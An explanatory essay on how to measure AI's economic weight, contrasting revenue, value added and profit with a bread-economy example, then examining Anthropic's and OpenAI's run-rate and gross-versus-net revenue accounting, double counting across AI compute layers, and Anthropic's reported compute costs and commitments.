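# Revenue, profit or value added: how to measure the economic weight of AI

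## What revenue, profit and value added each count

Forecasters often judge the economic weight of artificial intelligence (AI) by the revenue of AI developers, the companies that train frontier AI models and sell access to them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion a year in August 2026. This figure is a run rate, which scales up revenue from a recent short period to a full year. If benchmark scores and revenue both grow quickly for another year and the two companies pass $300 billion, You and Bye expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry even if the models then stop improving.

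If someone says AI will be transformative once it earns a trillion dollars a year, they could mean revenue, profit or value added. Revenue is everything customers pay. Value added is the quantity that statistical offices sum to get gross domestic product (GDP). In a single year, a firm can have large revenue, modest value added and a loss.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as momentous as the agricultural or industrial revolution. His more detailed version includes, among other cases, AI that can do the tasks behind most full-time jobs of 2016, or behind over half of world wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers. Neither version gives a sum of money, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compared such definitions,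 concluded that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean. One attempt to make the idea more precise is to choose a measure of AI's economic impact and call that impact transformative when the measure reaches a set level in dollars. The measure has to be chosen first, because the level has no meaning without it.

The definitions come from national accounting, which statistical offices use to add up a country's production, income and spending. The international rulebook is the System of National Accounts (SNA), whose latest edition dates from 2025. The United States follows its own version, run by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), whose *Glossary* (2016) describes its terms as mostly consistent with the international ones.

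### From sales to value added

*Measuring the Economy* (McCulla and Smith, 2015), the BEA's primer on GDP, explains the basic terms with an economy that makes only bread. A farmer grows wheat without buying anything and sells it to a miller for $1. The miller grinds it and sells the flour to a baker for $3. The baker sells the bread to a consumer for $7.

*Gross revenue* is everything customers pay for a firm's products, before subtracting any costs. Here the three sales bring in $1, $3 and $7, or $11 in total. But the economy has produced only $7 worth of bread, since the wheat and flour were used up in making it. Adding up the sales counts the wheat three times (as wheat, in the price of the flour, and in the price of the bread) and the flour twice.

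*Intermediate inputs* are the goods and services a firm buys from other firms and uses up in production. They include the miller's wheat, the baker's flour, and the computing capacity, or compute, that an AI developer rents to train models and run them for customers. *Gross output* is the value of everything a firm produces, including the value of its intermediate inputs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis treats it as principally a measure of sales or revenue, so gross output and revenue are nearly equal for most firms.

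Revenue and gross output differ in a few ways. For retailers and wholesalers, the BEA subtracts the cost of the goods they resell, so a shop that buys bread for $7 and sells it for $8 has $8 of revenue and $1 of gross output. Bread baked this year and sold next year counts as output this year and revenue next year. Under the SNA, a firm's output also includes assets it makes for its own use, and an AI developer's trained model can be such an asset.

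*Value added* is gross output minus intermediate inputs. The farmer adds $1, the miller $2 and the baker $4. The total is $7, exactly what the consumer paid for the bread, and this is no accident of the numbers: every purchase of an input appears once as a sale by one firm and once as a cost to another, so it cancels. What survives the cancelling is spending by final users. (In an economy with foreign trade the suppliers may be abroad, and then part of the value added belongs to another country's GDP.)

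The SNA recommends valuing output at "basic prices", which exclude taxes on the product itself, such as sales taxes. On that basis, GDP equals the sum of value added plus taxes on products, less subsidies on products, according to the draft production chapter in the UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024). The BEA includes those taxes in each industry's value added, so value added across industries sums directly to GDP. The bread economy has no sales tax, so both conventions give the same figures.

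Another drawback of summed revenue is that it depends on who owns whom. If the miller bought the farm, the wheat would no longer be sold between companies, and the revenue that the remaining companies report to their shareholders would drop from $11 to $10, even with the same amount of wheat grown and bread baked. Value added would still be $7, with $3 of it now at the merged firm.

### From value added to profit

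Value added can also be calculated by adding up the income that production generates. The Bureau of Economic Analysis divides this income into compensation of employees, taxes on production and imports less subsidies, and gross operating surplus. In McCulla and Smith's example, all the value added is labour income, so there is no profit. The table below therefore adds some invented detail to their example. It keeps their prices, scaled up to a hundred loaves, and includes staff, taxes and equipment for each producer, with more staff than the baker needs.

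| Dollars | Farmer | Miller | Baker | All three |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gross revenue (here equal to gross output) | 100 | 300 | 700 | 1,100 |
| Intermediate inputs | 0 | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| **Value added** | 100 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Pay | 60 | 120 | 370 | 550 |
| Production taxes | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Gross operating surplus | 35 | 70 | 20 | 125 |
| Depreciation | 15 | 30 | 70 | 115 |
| **Operating profit** | 20 | 40 | −50 | 10 |

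Pay covers wages, salaries and the employer's contributions to pensions and insurance. Production taxes are taxes a firm owes because it produces, such as local taxes on its buildings, but not tax on its profits. *Gross operating surplus* is the value added left after subtracting pay and production taxes. The BEA's glossary calls it "a profits-like measure", but it differs from profit because depreciation has not been subtracted. Depreciation is the loss in value of mills, ovens and other equipment as they wear out or become obsolete. *Operating profit* is revenue minus operating costs, including depreciation, before interest and income tax.

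The links between the measures fit on four lines:

```
value added = gross output − intermediate inputs
value added = pay + production taxes (less subsidies)
              + gross operating surplus
operating profit ≈ gross operating surplus − depreciation
```

The first two lines of arithmetic are exact by definition. The last holds only approximately, because companies and statistical offices keep different books. Companies generally depreciate equipment at its original cost, whereas the BEA values depreciation at current prices. A firm may also count as a current cost something that national accountants treat as investment, which makes its operating profit lower than the official surplus. Interest affects other kinds of profit, but not operating profit, which is calculated before interest is deducted. The draft chapter in the United Nations' *Earned income accounts* subtracts interest and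 rent payable from the operating surplus and adds property income received to get "entrepreneurial income", which it describes as close to profit or loss in business accounting.

On these figures, the bread economy has $1,100 of revenue, $700 of value added and $10 of operating profit. If the threshold for calling bread transformative were $500 a year, the industry would have passed it on revenue and value added, but would be only 2 per cent of the way there on operating profit.

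The word "gross" has two meanings here. Gross revenue and gross output are measured before subtracting intermediate inputs. Gross value added is measured after subtracting those inputs but before subtracting depreciation and depletion, the using-up of natural resources. Subtracting these as well gives net value added, which is $585 in the bread economy. The draft in the UK Statistics Authority's papers treats the net version as the better concept, because wear and tear is a real cost of production, and calls for statisticians to give net measures more emphasis. It keeps the gross version alongside because that is easier to estimate and more familiar. The same draft notes that depreciation and depletion may come to 10 per cent or more of GDP. In what follows, value added means the gross version unless the text says otherwise, since that is the version that corresponds to GDP.

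### Why a loss-making firm can have positive value added

The baker loses $50 and still adds $400 of value, more than the farmer and the miller together. This looks odd only if one thinks of value added as a kind of profit. Pay is a cost to the baker's owners, but in the national accounts it is a share of the value that the bakery's workers and ovens have created. Rearranging the identities gives

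```
value added ≈ operating profit + depreciation
              + production taxes + pay
```

so value added stays above zero as long as the operating loss is smaller than pay, production taxes and depreciation combined. For the baker those three come to $450. If a price war cut the takings from $700 to $300, just enough to pay for the flour, the loss would be $450 and value added would be nil. At any lower price the bakery would be using up more value in flour than it turned out in bread, and its value added would be negative.

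The operating surplus can turn negative well before that. Both draft chapters allow for it, and the United Nations text refers to the "surplus or deficit" that accrues from production. If the baker paid staff another $30, for example, the gross operating surplus would fall from $20 to −$10. Value added would stay at $400, because the extra pay moves income from the owners to the staff without changing what the bakery makes or buys.

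Revenue and profit together are therefore not enough to work out a firm's value added. A second bakery could also have $700 of revenue and a $50 loss, but buy ready-made dough for $600 and need few staff. Its other costs would be $80 of pay, $10 of production taxes and $60 of depreciation. Its value added would be $100, a quarter of the first bakery's. The two bakeries have the same revenue and the same loss, but they differ in how much of their money went to their own workers and equipment and how much went to suppliers.

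Equipment raises the same issue when a firm rents it. The SNA treats renting a machine or a building as buying a service, which is an intermediate input, whereas depreciation of a machine the firm owns is met out of value added. Suppose the miller sells the mill to a leasing company and rents it back for $50 a year. The miller's value added falls from $200 to $150. Operating profit falls by less, from $40 to $20, because the new owner now bears the $30 of depreciation. The leasing company, if it has no staff and buys nothing, adds $50 of value. The milling hasn't changed, and the economy's value added is still $700 and its profit still $10, but its summed revenue has risen to $1,150.

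How the miller financed the mill would have made no such difference. Interest on a loan is deducted after value added and operating surplus are calculated, so both are the same whether the miller buys the mill on credit or with savings. An AI developer that rents its compute is like the miller who rents the mill, while one that borrows to build its own data centres is like the miller who takes out a loan. Comparing the two developers on value added therefore picks up a difference in how they obtain their machines as well as any difference in what they do with them.

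### Revenue divided by GDP

GDP excludes intermediate inputs, but a firm's revenue includes them. Dividing revenue by GDP therefore compares a gross figure with one that is net of inputs (though not of depreciation). In the bread economy, the baker's revenue is 100 per cent of GDP, the miller's 43 per cent and the farmer's 14 per cent. These add up to 157 per cent, so they cannot be shares of GDP. Measured by value added, the shares are 57, 29 and 14 per cent, which sum to 100.

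The farmer bought no inputs, so the ratio equals the share. For everyone else, the ratio overstates the share. The overstatement is largest for firms that buy in most of what they sell. The second bakery, which buys ready-made dough, has seven times as much revenue as value added.

Forecasts of AI routinely compare its revenue with GDP. In one article, You and Bye describe AI revenue of between $100 billion and $200 billion a year as around one-thousandth the size of the world economy. They then ask how long that revenue would take to match the world economy if it kept tripling, an exercise they call very naive. In a footnote, they leave the exact relation between AI revenue and GDP outside the article's scope, but add that a new industry of more than $10 trillion a year would have a dramatic effect on the world in any case. That seems right, but at $1 trillion a year it matters much more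 whether the figure is revenue or value added.

Many buyers of AI are firms, so the developer is more often in the miller's position than the baker's. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, observe that most AI production counts as an intermediate good that nets out of final GDP. The sale nets out, but the developer's value added still counts toward GDP, just as the miller's $200 is part of the $700 even though the consumer does not buy flour.

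Karnofsky's test of over half of world wages is closer to GDP in this respect, because wages are part of value added. But it tests what AI could do, and an AI developer's revenue might be far smaller than the wages once paid for the same tasks.

The numerator and denominator of a proper share must measure the same kind of quantity. The baker's revenue is 64 per cent of the whole economy's gross output, and the baker's value added is 57 per cent of GDP. The second share is more useful for a threshold stated against GDP, but calculating it requires knowing how much the firm paid its suppliers, which revenue reports do not include.

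## How AI developers count their revenue

Most revenue figures that forecasters use for AI developers are run rates, including You and Bye's figure of $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Each company chooses its own formula for calculating them. Recognised revenue is what a firm books for a period that has ended. Accounting rules govern it, but they allow two developers to book similar sales at very different amounts. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026, when it publicly filed a Form S-1, the prospectus a company needs before selling shares to the public in the United States.

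### Run rates and recognised revenue

Anthropic charges some customers by how much they use its Claude models and others by monthly subscription. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, takes the company's formula from an amended version of the prospectus:

```
run rate = 13 × usage fees of the last 28 days
           + 12 × monthly subscription fees
```

One way to calculate an AI developer's annual run rate is to multiply usage fees from the last 28 days by 13, multiply monthly subscription revenue by 12, and add the results. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, nearly a year. Each period contains four of every weekday, so quiet weekends affect each total equally, whereas the number of weekend days varies between calendar months. The multiplier for subscriptions is 12 because subscribers pay monthly. A developer with $4 billion of usage fees in the last 28 days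 and $1 billion of monthly subscriptions would have a run rate of $52 billion + $12 billion = $64 billion.

OpenAI calculates its run rate by multiplying all its revenue from a recent four-week period by 13, according to the technology news site The Information. This gives nearly the same result as Anthropic's formula. A $20 monthly subscription adds about $239 to the run rate on OpenAI's method and $240 on Anthropic's.

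The press also calls run rate "annualised revenue" or ARR, for "annual recurring revenue". The word "recurring" suits subscriptions better than usage fees, since a customer who pays by use can stop at any time. Usage fees made up 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of service that Anthropic had yet to deliver, about a fifth of its run rate at the time.

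Multiplying by 13 also magnifies anything unusual in the 28-day window. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed to an anonymous story from May about a company that set no limits on its employees' use of Claude and spent half a billion dollars in one month. If the story is true and all the spending fell within one window, this one customer's mistake added $6.5 billion to the run rate, which Anthropic put at $47 billion that month.

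Under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the US rules for company accounts, a firm recognises revenue as it delivers the service, without applying a multiplier. If a customer pays for a year in advance, the firm counts a twelfth of the payment each month.

The table below compares the two measures for Anthropic. The recognised figures come from Sacra and Ehsan, except for the second quarter of 2025, which comes from Fortune (2026), and the starting point of $197 million, which comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Subtracting the known quarters from the known totals gives the first and last quarters of 2025. Willison collected most of the run rates up to May from Anthropic's announcements.

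| Quarter | Recognised revenue, $ billion | Times four, $ billion | Run rates, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 1 (around year end) |
| Q1 2025 | 0.38 | 1.5 | |
| Q2 2025 | 0.79 | 3.1 | |
| Q3 2025 | 1.38 | 5.5 | |
| Q4 2025 | 2.04 | 8.2 | 9 (year end) |
| Q1 2026 | 4.73 | 18.9 | 14 (12 February), 19 (end of February) |
| Q2 2026 | 11.56 | 46.2 | 30 (6 April), 47 (May) |
| Q3 2026 | 16.96 | 67.8 | 65 (July), 71 (30 September) |
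| Q4 2026 | | | 81 (31 October) |

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.956 billion, or about $68 billion a year. That lies between its run rates of $65 billion in July and $71 billion at the end of September because a quarter's revenue averages over three months, while a run rate covers only the last four weeks. The $81 billion figure is higher because October was a strong month. The quarterly figures give no sign that Anthropic's published run rates exaggerated its sales. They support Willison's argument in May that the run rates were trustworthy because Anthropic had given them to investors, who could sue over a false one, and because a prospectus would soon expose any invented figure.

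The gap between run rate and recognised revenue is much wider over a full year. You and Bye write that Anthropic grew its revenue from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025. Those are run rates for the beginning and end of the year, and Anthropic recognised $4.585 billion in revenue during 2025. Annual GDP is also a total for the year, so dividing the December run rate by 2025 GDP would make Anthropic look about twice as large as it was.

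How far the two diverge depends on growth. If revenue grows steadily by a factor *m* over a year and the run rate at the end is *R*, then adding up the revenue of the whole year gives

```
revenue of the past year = R × (1 − 1/m) / ln m
```

If a company's run rate triples at a steady pace over a year, its revenue for that year is 61 per cent of the final run rate. With tenfold growth, it is 39 per cent. The same calculation gives $3.6 billion for Anthropic in 2025, less than the actual figure, because its growth was fastest in the first half of the year. At either pace, the run rate reaches any given dollar level about five months before revenue over the preceding 12 months does.

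Anthropic warns that its run rate is not a forecast or a substitute for GAAP revenue, that no outside party has verified it, and that it can fluctuate around holidays. The company also expects growth in the run rate to slow, perhaps sharply. Some of the revenue comes from customers whose access Anthropic may later end. According to Sacra, the company estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5 to 7 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

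### The report of $100 billion

According to the filing, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion on 31 October 2026, after rising by $10 billion in a month, so it was about $71 billion on 30 September. This contradicts press reports in September that put it above $100 billion.

Recognised revenue supports the same conclusion. A run rate of $100 billion requires about $7.7 billion of sales in 28 days. If those 28 days fell in the third quarter, the other 64 days brought in only $9.3 billion, a pace of $53 billion a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue would have had to stay well below July's $65 billion for most of the quarter and run at nearly double that slower pace for four weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had passed a combined run rate of $100 billion by August, on You and Bye's count, but neither had done so alone.

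In *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it*, Albergotti (2026) warned in April that leaked figures rarely match what companies report once they go public. The leaked $100 billion figure for Anthropic did not match, but the run rates the company had announced itself were largely accurate.

### Principal and agent

A developer that sells through another company's platform has to decide which of them is the principal in the sale. Under the American revenue standard, ASC 606, the *principal* is the company that controls the product or service before the customer receives it, while an *agent* only arranges for someone else to provide it. Accountants look at who is responsible for delivery, who loses money if stock goes unsold, and who sets the price. The principal books the full price as revenue (gross booking), and the agent books only its fee or share (net booking).

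Suppose a shop sells a loaf for $8 and the baker gets $7. If the baker sets the price and takes back unsold loaves, the baker is probably the principal, with $8 of revenue and a $1 selling cost. If the shop buys the loaf outright and bears the risk, the baker has $7 of revenue and no selling cost. Either way, the baker has $7 to spend on flour, staff and ovens, so operating profit is the same. Value added is also the same, because the shop's $1 is subtracted as an intermediate input. Whether a company crosses a revenue threshold can therefore depend on how its accountants classify a sale, a problem that thresholds set in profit or value added avoid.

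Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Anthropic's Claude through their cloud platforms, and Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models on Azure. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarises The Information's reporting, the two developers book these sales differently. Anthropic considers itself the principal, so it counts everything the customer pays as revenue and lists the cloud company's share under sales and marketing costs. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure and counts only the 20 per cent that Microsoft passes on.

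OpenAI also made payments in the opposite direction, handing Microsoft 20 per cent of its own revenue. It reported revenue before deducting that payment, so on direct sales it booked gross, just as Anthropic does. One dollar from a customer therefore appeared in the developers' figures as follows in early 2026:

| What the customer bought | Developer's revenue | The cloud company's part |
|---|---:|---|
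| Claude, through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | $1.00 | Its share is a sales cost for Anthropic |
| An OpenAI model, from Microsoft on Azure | $0.20 | Microsoft keeps $0.80 |
| An OpenAI model, from OpenAI directly | $1.00 | OpenAI pays Microsoft $0.20 as a cost |

The developers in the first two rows may have kept similar amounts, even though their reported revenue is very different. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Set to Pay Cloud Partners $80 Billion Through 2029* cites people familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that about half the gross profit on its sales through Amazon went to Amazon. Gross profit is what is left of the price after paying Amazon to run the model. Suppose, for illustration, that running the model costs 50 cents of each dollar. Amazon would then take another 25 cents as its share, and Anthropic would keep 25 cents. This is close to the 20 cents OpenAI keeps, but Anthropic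 would report five times as much revenue.

### The dispute of April 2026

This difference led to a public dispute soon after 6 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion. OpenAI's latest reported figure, from the end of February, was $25 billion, so Anthropic appeared to have overtaken it.

On 12 April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in an internal memo that Anthropic's run rate was "inflated", as Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reported the next day. She said the figure was about $8 billion too high, and should be nearer $22 billion, because Anthropic included Amazon's and Google's shares of the revenue it split with them. Anthropic made no immediate comment to Axios. According to Drecksler (2026), Anthropic maintained that its accounting was consistent with GAAP and that it was the principal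 in these transactions, with the cloud companies acting as distribution channels.

Albergotti had published the same number two days before the memo, but his source said that OpenAI would add up to $8 billion to its own run rate if it switched to gross booking. Since OpenAI counted 20 cents of each dollar, an extra $8 billion would mean that Azure customers were spending $10 billion a year on its models, of which OpenAI was reporting $2 billion. Dresser's $8 billion was an amount to subtract from Anthropic's figure. The two claims may have a common origin, but neither is evidence for the other.

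Her figure also looks high beside other estimates of the share of revenue Anthropic pays out. Taking $8 billion off $30 billion is a 27 per cent cut. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances put the share at 6 to 10 per cent in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, which would be about $2 billion to $3 billion. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's projected revenue-sharing payments were roughly a tenth of its projected revenue.

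The two sides may have been subtracting different things. In the illustration above, the cloud company's share was 25 cents of each dollar, and the share plus the cost of running the model came to 75 cents. If customers were buying $10.7 billion of Claude a year through the clouds, removing only the share would lower Anthropic's run rate by $2.7 billion, or 9 per cent. Removing both would lower it by $8 billion. The second subtraction is closer to what OpenAI did on Azure, where Microsoft sold the model and ran it on its own machines. The cost figure in this reconstruction is invented, so it can't establish how Dresser reached her number, but it shows that "net revenue" is ambiguous when the cloud company that sells the model also supplies the computing.

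Accountants have not agreed on which treatment is right. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* also describes both treatments as permissible under GAAP.

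In Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was reporting revenue on a basis that would survive an audit by one of the big accounting firms. His complaint is reasonable for run rates, which GAAP does not define, but less persuasive for gross booking, which GAAP allows where the seller is the principal.

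### How much of the gap is accounting

By summer the run rates were further apart, at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. Counting both companies' revenue the same way narrows the $25 billion gap, though estimates differ on how much.

| Adjustment | Anthropic, $ billion | OpenAI, $ billion | Gap, $ billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 65 | 40 | 25 |
| Anthropic net, at 6 to 10 per cent | 58.5 to 61 | 40 | 18.5 to 21 |
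| OpenAI gross, adding April's $8 billion | 65 | 48 | 17 |
| Anthropic net, at Dresser's 27 per cent | 48 | 40 | 8 |

The adjustments are alternatives, so they should not be added together. The 6 to 10 per cent range has the best support, because the separate report put payments at about a tenth. On that basis, accounting explains between a sixth and a quarter of the gap. In April, the choice of method could decide which company was larger. Dresser's proportion would have put OpenAI ahead, with $25 billion against Anthropic's $22 billion, and Albergotti's adjustment also put it ahead, with up to $33 billion against $30 billion. By the summer, Anthropic was larger under every method, even with Dresser's proportion.

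Anthropic does not seem to have changed its accounting method for the prospectus. The figures that Fortune saw in documents in August, $4.73 billion for the first quarter and a preliminary total of more than $11.5 billion for the second, match those in the public filing. Recognised revenue is also consistent with the run rates that Dresser criticised. Linear interpolation between the run rates from the end of December to 6 April gives about $4 billion for the first quarter, and Anthropic recognised $4.7 billion. If it had switched to net booking, recognised revenue would probably have been lower than the run rates implied.

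OpenAI has no public prospectus to check, because it has filed for a listing only confidentially and expects to go public in 2027, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. When Anthropic's run rate had reached $65 billion, Axios still described OpenAI as booking only its own share of some partner sales. But OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had changed. On 27 April 2026, two weeks after the memo, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would no longer pay it a revenue share. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap.

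Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) confirms that the change covers the OpenAI products Microsoft resells on its cloud, so the 20 cents in the table above seems to have become zero. If an Azure customer spends another million dollars on OpenAI's models, Microsoft's revenue rises by a million and OpenAI's does not rise. The new agreement also lets OpenAI sell through any other cloud, and it could book those sales gross or net depending on who controls the service. OpenAI's revenue therefore measures customer spending on its models slightly differently before and after April 2026, and a trend line through both periods will mix growth in use with the change in the contract.

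## Payments for computing and the double counting of AI revenue

AI developers pay much of their revenue to the companies whose computers train and run their models, and those companies report the same money as their own revenue. Adding up revenue across the industry therefore counts some dollars two or three times, as with the wheat in the bread economy. Exponential View, a research group founded by the technology writer Azeem Azhar, tried to remove this double counting in its 2026 study *State of the AI Economy*.

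### One customer's $100

The study sorts the companies that earn AI revenue into three layers. Application companies sell finished products, such as the coding tool Cursor. Developers supply the models behind those products. Hosts own data centres and rent out their capacity. The hosts include the cloud divisions of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and newer specialists ("neoclouds") such as CoreWeave. Some companies work in more than one layer, as OpenAI does by selling both the ChatGPT application and direct access to its models.

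A summary of the study, Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, follows $100 that a customer pays to Cursor. Cursor pays roughly $60 of it to Anthropic or OpenAI to use their models, and the model company pays roughly $30 of that to a host.

| Dollars | Revenue | Paid to the next layer | Kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Application company | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Developer | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Host | 30 | 0 | 30 |
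| **Total** | 190 | 90 | 100 |

The three firms report $190 of revenue, although the customer paid only $100. *Deduplicated revenue* is AI revenue summed over firms after subtracting what they pay one another. Here it is $40 + $30 + $30 = $100.

Business Engineer describes the last column as the value added by each layer. The logic is the same, but national accountants would subtract more. The study removes only payments between AI companies, so the host's $30 still includes the cost of its electricity, and Cursor's $40 still includes any spending on advertising. Under the national accounts definition, the value added of the three firms would total less than $100, and some of the rest would be the value added of the power company and the advertising agency. Deduplicated revenue is therefore an upper limit on the value added of the AI companies in the chain, as long as none of them relies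 on investors' money to cover its costs.

### How Exponential View reached its totals

After removing double counting, the study puts revenue from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, at $110 billion for the 12 months to June 2026. Multiplying June's revenue by 12 gives an annual pace of $175 billion.

Azhar explained the method in an interview, published as Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. His team estimated the revenue of about a thousand companies that say they work in generative AI, using regulatory filings where available and press leaks otherwise. They then built financial models of the main developers and of the AI businesses inside Microsoft, Google and Amazon to work out how much of each firm's revenue went to its suppliers. They checked whether each company's chips and electrical capacity could plausibly support the revenue assigned to it. They also compared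 old estimates with new leaks and found that their forecasts had been too low, largely because Anthropic grew so fast.

The past year's total of $110 billion is 63 per cent of the final annual pace of $175 billion. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate, it must have grown about 2.75-fold over the year, which is close to the tripling that Azhar reports between early 2025 and early 2026. Both totals come from the same model, so this shows only that the estimate is internally consistent.

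A bigger problem is that the total includes spending by AI developers themselves. Azhar says the $110 billion covers what OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers spend on training capacity at cloud companies, as well as what businesses and consumers spend on AI. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, also notes in *AI Is Getting Way Too Expensive*, published in Where's Your Ed At, that the figure includes OpenAI's and Anthropic's cloud spending. Developers have paid for much of their training with investors' money, so the total can exceed what customers paid.

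Suppose the developer in the chain raises $20 from investors and spends it on a training run at the same host. The host's revenue rises from $30 to $50. If the study subtracts the whole $50 from the developer's $60 of sales, the developer keeps $10 and the total is still $100. If the study subtracts only the $30 spent on serving customers, the total rises to $120, although the customer still paid $100. Azhar's description fits the second treatment. A trained model can count as an investment, like a new oven in the bakery, which would justify this treatment, but then the total no longer measures customer demand.

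This may also help explain why the hosts' share is so much larger in the study's totals than in the $100 example. Business Engineer puts the hosts' share of deduplicated revenue in the first quarter of 2026 at 82 per cent, the developers' at 11 per cent and the application companies' at 7 per cent. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, splits the same quarter's $30 billion differently, with $22.5 billion (75 per cent) going to data centres, $5 billion (17 per cent) to developers and $2.5 billion (8 per cent) to applications. On either estimate, hosts receive at least three-quarters of the total, compared with 30 per cent of the Cursor customer's money. Some difference is to be expected, because hosts also rent capacity directly to businesses that buy nothing from Cursor or Anthropic. The Cursor example shows how deduplication works, but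 it is a poor guide to how the industry divides its revenue.

The layer shares matter when a forecaster compares developers with the industry. Epoch AI cites the $175 billion in a footnote to the article in which You and Bye put the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion. Dividing one by the other would overstate the two companies' share of the industry, at 60 per cent, because the $105 billion includes everything they pay to hosts, whereas the $175 billion counts those payments only once. After deduplication, all developers and application companies together kept between 18 and 25 per cent of industry revenue in the first quarter.

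The study also excludes China and purchases of chips, which hosts buy as equipment. Cloud companies do not report their AI sales consistently, so the estimate for the largest layer relies heavily on the team's own models. Azhar says the team gave every number a confidence rating and that the work is not an audit.

Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* gives a lower estimate than Exponential View's: $63 billion to $73 billion as of May 2026, after removing overlapping sales. Dubach covers 68 vendors, includes only revenue that filings or executives' statements support, and calls the result a conservative floor. He counts only sales to businesses, whereas Exponential View also counts consumers and training. Both estimates could therefore be right, and the gap of about $40 billion gives some idea of how much the choice of scope and evidence affects the total.

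### What Anthropic pays for compute

Anthropic's prospectus replaces some of this modelling with reported figures. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had compute costs of $18.8 billion and revenue of $33.2 billion, or 57 cents of compute costs for each dollar of revenue.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the amount for the first half, $8.945 billion. Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, so subtraction yields the first and third. Tully also reports the ratio of revenue to compute expense, which Anthropic calls "compute efficiency". He gives it as both 0.67 and 0.69 for the last quarter of 2025, and either value implies compute expense of about $3 billion.

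| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Compute expense, $ billion | Compute as share of revenue | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | about 3.0 | about 147% | about 0.68 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% | 1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% | 2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% | 1.72 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 33.2 | 18.8 | 57% | 1.77 |

The developer in the $100 example spends half its revenue on compute, close to Anthropic's share in the second quarter of 2026. At the late 2025 ratio, the same developer would have spent about $88 on compute while earning $60 in revenue, and the three firms would have reported $248 of revenue between them. Deduplication still gives the correct total if the developer's contribution can be negative ($40 − $28 + $88 = $100). Setting that contribution to zero would give $128 instead.

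Compute expense rose again relative to revenue in the third quarter. About 80 cents of each additional dollar of revenue since the second quarter went on additional compute. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. That was about half of the quarter's compute expense.

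Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and contractual discounts also reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back would raise the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.78, so lower prices explain little of the fall from 2.08.

Such swings make it unreliable to estimate hosts' revenue as a fixed multiple of developers' revenue. Between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about eightfold, while its compute expense rose a little more than threefold. A forecaster who assumed in December that hosts would keep receiving $1.47 for every dollar of Anthropic's revenue would have predicted a compute expense of $25 billion in the third quarter, two and a half times the actual amount.

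### Commitments to buy more

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more compute than it uses now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations from the amendment of 10 November, mostly for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

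Earlier reports gave smaller totals. Tully added up seven infrastructure contracts in the October prospectus and got $630 billion. Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of that, or $441 billion. The amendment of 2 November gave a total of $895.4 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September. The October version had left that total blank, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that commitments rose by $265 billion in a week.

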